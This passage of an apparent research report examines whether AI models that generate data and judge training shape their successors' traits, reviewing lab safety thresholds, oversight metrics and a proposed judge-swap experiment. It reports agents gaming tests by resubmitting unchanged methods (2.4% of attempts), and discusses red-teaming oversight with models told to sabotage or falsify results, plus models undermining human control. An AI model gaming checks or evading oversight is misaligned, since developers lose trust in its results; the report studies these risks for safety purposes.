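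The tests still missed some side effects. The agents' methods had to preserve general ability, but the chosen methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores in all ten cases, in several by 10 points or more. These methods passed the check because it reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

People were less involved in the scoring elsewhere in the study. Chen and colleagues confirmed their results with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. In the experiment closest to building a successor, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The Petri score was the target in this experiment, rather than a check on the results. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version,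 which needed only about 2,400 examples, scored 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

This is a striking result for a model that chose the training data for a stronger one, though the ten failures cover only part of alignment. The result also relies more heavily on the assumption about evaluators. If a judge from the Claude family shared a blind spot with the Claude model writing the data, training towards the judge's score wouldn't remove the blind spot and might enlarge it. Nobody tested this by deliberately introducing a shared blind spot.

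The study's wording changed on this point. In the first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version refers instead to pre-specified tests and replaces "Reliably" in the title with "Well-characterized". The narrower claim is easier to defend. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve against if a failure is too new or too rare to have a test.

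A monitor also caught agents cheating on the tests in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Gradual decline and sudden failure

As models make more choices without leaving usable records, developers gradually become less able to trace faults to specific choices. They can trace more faults only to a whole procedure, or not at all. Better records can reverse this, and agents can keep more detailed records than people do.

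The time available to fix a fault also shrinks gradually, and Chen and colleagues' agents may offset some of that loss by finding a repair in two days. But they can't start until someone has noticed the failure and written a test for it. A fault that isn't fixed by one deadline usually lasts for another generation or two. That delay was tolerable for goblins, but it wouldn't be for a fault that did irreversible harm on first release.

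The assumption about evaluators can fail suddenly. Suppose a fault persists from model to model, and an evaluator that doesn't share it has a 50% chance of catching it in each generation. The chance that the fault goes uncaught through ten generations is about one in a thousand. If the company then replaces that evaluator with its newest model, which has the fault too, the chance of catching it may drop to zero. Test scores would not reveal this drop and might even improve.

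Developers trace and repair a problem only after someone notices it, so good records and fast repairs don't help if the evaluator misses it. In the goblin case, millions of OpenAI's users could see that something was odd. But users can't spot a trait that shows only across thousands of answers, such as a slight preference for one programming language.

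## Which observable threshold would settle the question?

If neither users nor evaluators would notice a slight bias, we need another way to tell whether models have begun to determine their successors' traits. Companies, scientists and policy researchers have proposed several thresholds, most of them meant to warn of rapid progress or dangerous capabilities. A threshold that is a poor test of this question may therefore still work well for its intended purpose.

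Four things matter for this dispute:

- whether the threshold measures developers' control over a model's traits, or only the pace of development
- whether people outside the company can observe it
- whether a company could change the figure without changing what it does
- whether it shows before the change or after it

### The share of work that AI leads

The easiest figure for companies to publish is the share of their work at a given automation level, such as the 26% that Anthropic reported for August 2026. This figure gives a data filter and a log formatter equal weight, and it depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Suppose a list has 60 tasks and 15 of them, or 25%, are at level 4. If someone splits five of those 15 into three smaller tasks each, the list has 70 tasks with 25 at level 4, and the share rises to 36% even though nothing at the company has changed.

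Epoch AI splits a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. That makes sense for forecasting, but it doesn't separate out the tasks that apply a standard to data, rewards or trained variants. A company could report automation levels for those tasks alone. If AI led 80% of them and 26% of the work overall, the 80% figure would be better evidence for the selection view. The data could come from internal usage logs, which Epoch AI suggests sorting into kinds of work, such as "deciding what experiment to run next". Because the narrower figure would only measure who did the work, it still wouldn't show whether the successor came out differently.

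The size of a change in such figures can also mislead. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate most of its research and still depend on people for one activity, such as setting the direction. Automating that last activity might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. If the last activity were judging the training data, automating it could likewise greatly change who has control, with little effect on the metrics.

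### Speed and self-improvement levels

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define thresholds for automated AI research, mostly by speed or by how much human work a model could do.

Anthropic has changed its definition of the threshold more than once. From March 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in question, AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on subjective assessments more than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy, which set the threshold at AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

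Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of revisions that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole. The changes Anthropic lists for versions 3.2 and 3.3 concern other matters.

These two readings are far apart. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but even half the median estimate would have met a productivity threshold of two. METR put the acceleration of progress itself at only about twofold, and not until October.

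Even the clearer definition requires estimating how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.6 times its earlier level, which is below the threshold.

One way to measure progress is to compare how much computing power it takes each year to reach the same test score. Chan and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs. They cite a comparison of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at one scale of training and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. A company that had mainly bought more chips could therefore appear to have made a discovery.

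OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement partly because it could create new challenges for human control, but the threshold for its "High" level measures how much a model helps researchers. A model reaches it if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework also refers to a superhuman research scientist without giving a criterion for recognising one. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's published report on testing that model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that the company was still applying the framework in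 August 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026 version) has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Acceleration can be observed only after it has happened, but tests could show that a model has reached the automation level before anyone relies on it. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially", and it may use internal data to decide whether a model has reached either level. A newsletter article, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

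The April version also introduced a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. This level is more relevant to the present question than speed is, but it concerns a model that gets around its overseers, and a judge model that slightly prefers one kind of answer doesn't do that.

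What companies must do after crossing these thresholds also has little to do with successors' traits. At either research level, Google DeepMind requires stronger protection for the model's weights. It also requires a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways, but not before developing it further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic commits at its threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap. Unless a company counts grading training data as a high-risk use, it could cross these thresholds without reconsidering which model does the grading.

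A company may also treat a threshold as crossed because it has become less certain, without having measured the capability itself. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. Anthropic had similar trouble ruling out AI R&D-4. Treating the threshold as crossed is prudent when the danger is serious, but it doesn't show that the model has the capability, so it can't settle a dispute about what has happened.

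### A red line about human approval

The IDAIS-Beijing statement of 2024 comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. Toner and colleagues note that the first red line it suggests is "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", under which AI systems should not improve themselves without human approval.

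A company could break this red line while progressing slowly, because the rule is about control and the speed thresholds are about pace. Joshua Clymer and colleagues' *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) separates these two dangers, and Toner and colleagues took the distinction from that paper.

Whether anyone has already broken the rule depends on what a person has to approve. If a person must approve every judgement that shapes a new model, Anthropic broke the rule in 2022 with Constitutional AI, because nobody approved each of the judge model's comparisons. This version would also forbid most current post-training. If approving the whole training run is enough, probably no large company has broken the rule, but it would permit almost anything that someone signs off on.

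Under a more useful, intermediate reading, approval might count only if it met the tracking and tracing conditions, so a signature alone would not be enough. Even then, inspectors might not discover a breach until training had finished.

### Measures of oversight

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, ten of which bear on oversight. The most direct measure of the oversight gap is a retrospective count of defects. A company randomly samples what AI has produced, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring a training run. It records how people reviewed each item, what defects were found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If defects become more frequent, the gap has probably widened.

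Comparing well-reviewed with lightly reviewed work could make careful review look harmful, because people presumably spend the most time on the riskiest changes, and those could contain more defects than the rest. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning the level of review for a small share of changes.

For successors' traits, the bigger problem is how to define a defect. Chan and colleagues list bugs, errors, security weaknesses and wrong settings, but none of these covers a judge's consistent bias. To detect that bias, the samples would have to include batches of the judge's decisions, and people would have to make the same choices independently for comparison.

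Several of the other metrics could help too:

- **Red-teaming of oversight.** In a copy of its own systems, a company instructs a model to sabotage experiments or falsify results, and reports how much of this its monitors catch. Chan and colleagues also mention a related exercise in which one team hid an objective in a language model and others tried to find it. That exercise tests the assumption that developers would notice a trait they hadn't intended.
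- **A survey on important decisions.** After each one, staff report whether AI drew up the options and whether they adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. Chan and colleagues' examples include launching training runs and dividing computing power between teams. The choice of a judge model belongs on the list as well.
- **Time records.** Software measures how long researchers spend checking AI's work, though an hour of tired skimming counts the same as an hour of careful reading.
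- **Permission lists.** The company records what AI systems may do and what approval they need first. An entry for changing a rubric or replacing a judge would reveal a weakness before anyone exploited it, provided that staff followed the list.

Outsiders can observe very little of this. Chan and colleagues consider the survey on important decisions highly sensitive because it exposes a company's strategy, and suggest that governments could collect the responses confidentially. They also worry that companies might understate their automation to avoid government intervention. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But Toner and colleagues conclude that neither this law nor the European Union's code of practice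 does much to make indicators of automated research public.

### Who designs the experiments

Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much computing power a company devotes to experiments designed mostly by AI and to experiments designed mostly by people. Computing power is expensive, so the ratio could show how far a company's leaders trust AI's research taste. It is harder to fake than an opinion survey because companies already track their computing use closely.

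The ratio can still mislead, because experiments differ enormously in size. A company might spend 70% of its research computing on one large training run that people designed, and 30% on 10,000 small experiments that AI designed. The ratio would be about 0.43, which suggests that people are firmly in charge, even though the small experiments may have determined nearly every setting of the large run.

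It can also be hard to say who designed an experiment. If a researcher asks for "something that improves honesty" and an agent plans the details, either could count as the designer. If a person designs the whole experiment but lets a judge model choose the winner, the ratio would miss the choice that matters most to the selection view. Toner and colleagues marked some indicators as especially feasible or especially valuable, but gave neither mark to the distribution of research spending. They thought it more valuable to track the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies hand over to AI, including how often people step in and the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author.

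| Candidate | Control or pace? | Can outsiders observe it? | Can a company game it? | Before or after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work at level 4 or above | Neither directly; amount of work delegated | Only what the company publishes | Easily, by how it divides and rates tasks | After |
| Anthropic's doubling of progress | Pace | Partly, through reviews such as METR's | Partly, through the baseline and the share it credits to AI | After |
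| OpenAI's "High" level | Usefulness to researchers | Hardly; no outside evaluator for GPT-5.5 | Easily, because the comparison with an assistant is a judgement | Possibly before |
| Google DeepMind's acceleration level | Pace | Hardly | Easily, because "substantially" has no number | After |
| Google DeepMind's automation level | Ability to replace research teams | Partly, if outsiders can test the model | Partly, through the choice of tests | Before |
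| IDAIS-Beijing red line | Control, if approval requires understanding | Hardly | Easily, with a signature | The rule applies before; a breach may show only after |
| Defect counts (Chan and colleagues) | Control over single outputs | With confidential reporting or an audit | Partly, through the definition of a defect | After |
| Permission lists (Chan and colleagues) | Control over actions | With confidential reporting or an audit | Partly, if practice differs from the list | Before |
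| Computing for AI-designed experiments (Toner and colleagues) | Trust in AI's research taste | Total computing partly, the split hardly | Easily, by how it labels designs | After |

### Swapping the judge

An experiment could test control over traits more directly than any of these indicators. This report proposes its own, which follows from the selection argument. If a judge model determines traits that people's instructions leave open, replacing only the judge should change those traits.

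1. The experimenters fix a starting model, a written selection criterion, 10,000 requests and four candidate answers to each request.
2. They choose five judges: two language models from different families, a copy of one of them with a small bias added on purpose, and two separate panels of people. In a sixth condition, a program picks answers at random.
3. They list 20 traits in advance, such as answer length, flattery and a preference for one programming language. For each trait, they measure every judge's bias on pairs of answers that other people consider equally good by the criterion.
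4. Each judge picks the best of the four answers to every request.
5. For each judge, the experimenters train five successors on its picks. All start from the same weights, and only the random seed differs.
6. They measure the 20 traits with simple programs where possible, and otherwise with human raters who don't know which judge was involved.
7. They then continue for four more generations with the model judges. Some chains keep the original judge, while in the others each successor becomes the next judge.

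The main result is how much of a judge's bias reaches the successor. For a given trait, let s(j) be the log-odds that an answer from judge j's successors shows the trait, s(people) the same figure for successors of the human panels, and b(j) the judge's bias relative to those panels. Then

s(j) − s(people) = λ · b(j)

plus chance variation. If λ is zero, the trait follows the criterion as people apply it. If λ is clearly positive, the trait also follows the judge. The theory of curated retraining predicts a λ of about 0.75 after one generation with four candidates. If the judge stays the same and no human data enters, λ should be about 3.75 after five generations.

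With the small bias from the earlier programming language example (b = 0.2), a trait present in 50% of answers would rise to about 54% in one generation and 68% in five. Suppose chance typically shifts the result of a single training run by about two percentage points. Researchers who trained one successor per judge could then easily miss the one-generation rise, but with five per judge they would probably detect it.

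The two human panels provide a baseline for interpreting the result, because people have biases too, as the two flocks of Leicester sheep showed. If the panels' successors differ from each other as much as the two judge models' successors do, models pose no special problem. The deliberately biased judge tests the method. If its known bias doesn't reach the successors, the training was too weak or the measurements were too crude, and finding no effect elsewhere would mean little. The random picks show what the training does without any selection.

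The experimenters should also choose judges that do about equally well on questions with checkable answers, so that they don't mistake incompetence for bias. They should train all the weights, since Nief and colleagues saw hidden traits pass only with low-rank training. One of the judges should share a base model with the successors, because that may help hidden traits pass. They could also vary the amount of human data in the later generations to look for a critical human share.

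Rewriting the criterion given to the judges would show how much people's words matter. For example, the experimenters could tell every judge to ignore which programming language an answer recommends. They shouldn't report the result as a percentage of human control, because they could make the effect look larger by choosing two criteria that differ more.

A difference between successors wouldn't by itself be a difference in kind, because developers who could find and remove it would still be in control. A separate team should therefore examine the successors with a company's usual tests, without knowing about the judges. The two views predict different results:

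| What the experimenters measure | Tool view | Selection view |
|---|---|---|
| Successors of different judge models under the same criterion | Differ no more than successors of the two human panels | Differ more, in the direction of each judge's bias |
| Successors after people rewrite the criterion to exclude a known bias | The bias is gone | Some of it remains |
| Chains in which each successor becomes the judge | The difference stays small or shrinks | The difference grows |
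| The separate team's findings | It finds the important differences | It misses many of them |

Computing would be cheap for small open models. The first phase needs 30 successors, and continuing with the three model judges, each with and without updating and with five seeds, adds 120 more. If each takes eight hours on one chip at $3 an hour, all 150 cost $3,600. Human judges would cost more. At two minutes per pick, each panel needs about 333 hours, so both would cost about $20,000 at $30 an hour. Having both panels judge all five seeds for four further generations would cost another $400,000, so the later generations would probably have to be limited to a single human-judged chain, at about $40,000. These are rough assumptions, but the difference between computing and human costs helps explain why companies use judge models.

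A large company couldn't repeat its full post-training 30 times. But before using a new judge model on a real successor, it could run one short stage of post-training several times with the old judge and several times with the new one. That would at least show whether the new judge changes the traits the company measures.

Outside researchers could run the whole experiment on open models, but they would need access from a company to test its own models. A company could make the result look reassuring by choosing two judges with the same bias. The model judges in Laurito and colleagues' study shared a strong preference for model-written product descriptions, so swapping one for another might have changed little. The human panels would reveal such a shared bias, and an outside auditor could choose the second judge and the traits after the company had fixed everything else. The list of traits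 would still leave out any that nobody had thought of. Asking people to describe any consistent difference they notice between two successors would catch some of these, but they could miss subtle ones.

### Could each side explain the result away?

Toner and colleagues found that both camps at their workshop could explain away evidence about the pace of progress. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expects fast progress can reply that they only need better software tools and will then quickly catch up. When AI takes over more tasks, the sceptic can answer that these were the easy ones. Each side is predicting what will happen later, so it can always wait for the trend to return to what it expected.

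Answers to questions about control are harder to explain away, because these questions concern how a judge affects a successor now. Experimenters can retrain the successor with a different judge, while nobody can rerun the next five years of AI progress. But both sides could still dispute the result. If the successor picked up the judge's bias, defenders of the tool view could say that the experimenters had written a vague criterion or picked a poor judge. If it didn't, defenders of the selection view could say that the affected trait was not among those tested or that the models were too small.

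Some of those replies would be fair, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on which results would count against each view. They might agree that the selection view has failed for this kind of training if λ stays below 0.1 for all 20 traits over five generations while the planted bias shows up clearly. If λ exceeded 0.5 for several traits and the separate team found fewer than half of the differences, defenders of the tool view would have to give up the claim that writing the criterion and approving the finished model is enough. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but setting them in advance would make the result harder to reinterpret.

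The objection about size would be the hardest to settle this way. A larger model might follow the written criterion more faithfully, or it might pass on subtler preferences, and experiments on small models can't show which. Repeating the experiment at three or four sizes would reveal a trend, but extending that trend to the largest models would again be a prediction. Any result would also apply only to the judges in the experiment, so a company would need to repeat the experiment whenever it adopted a new judge.
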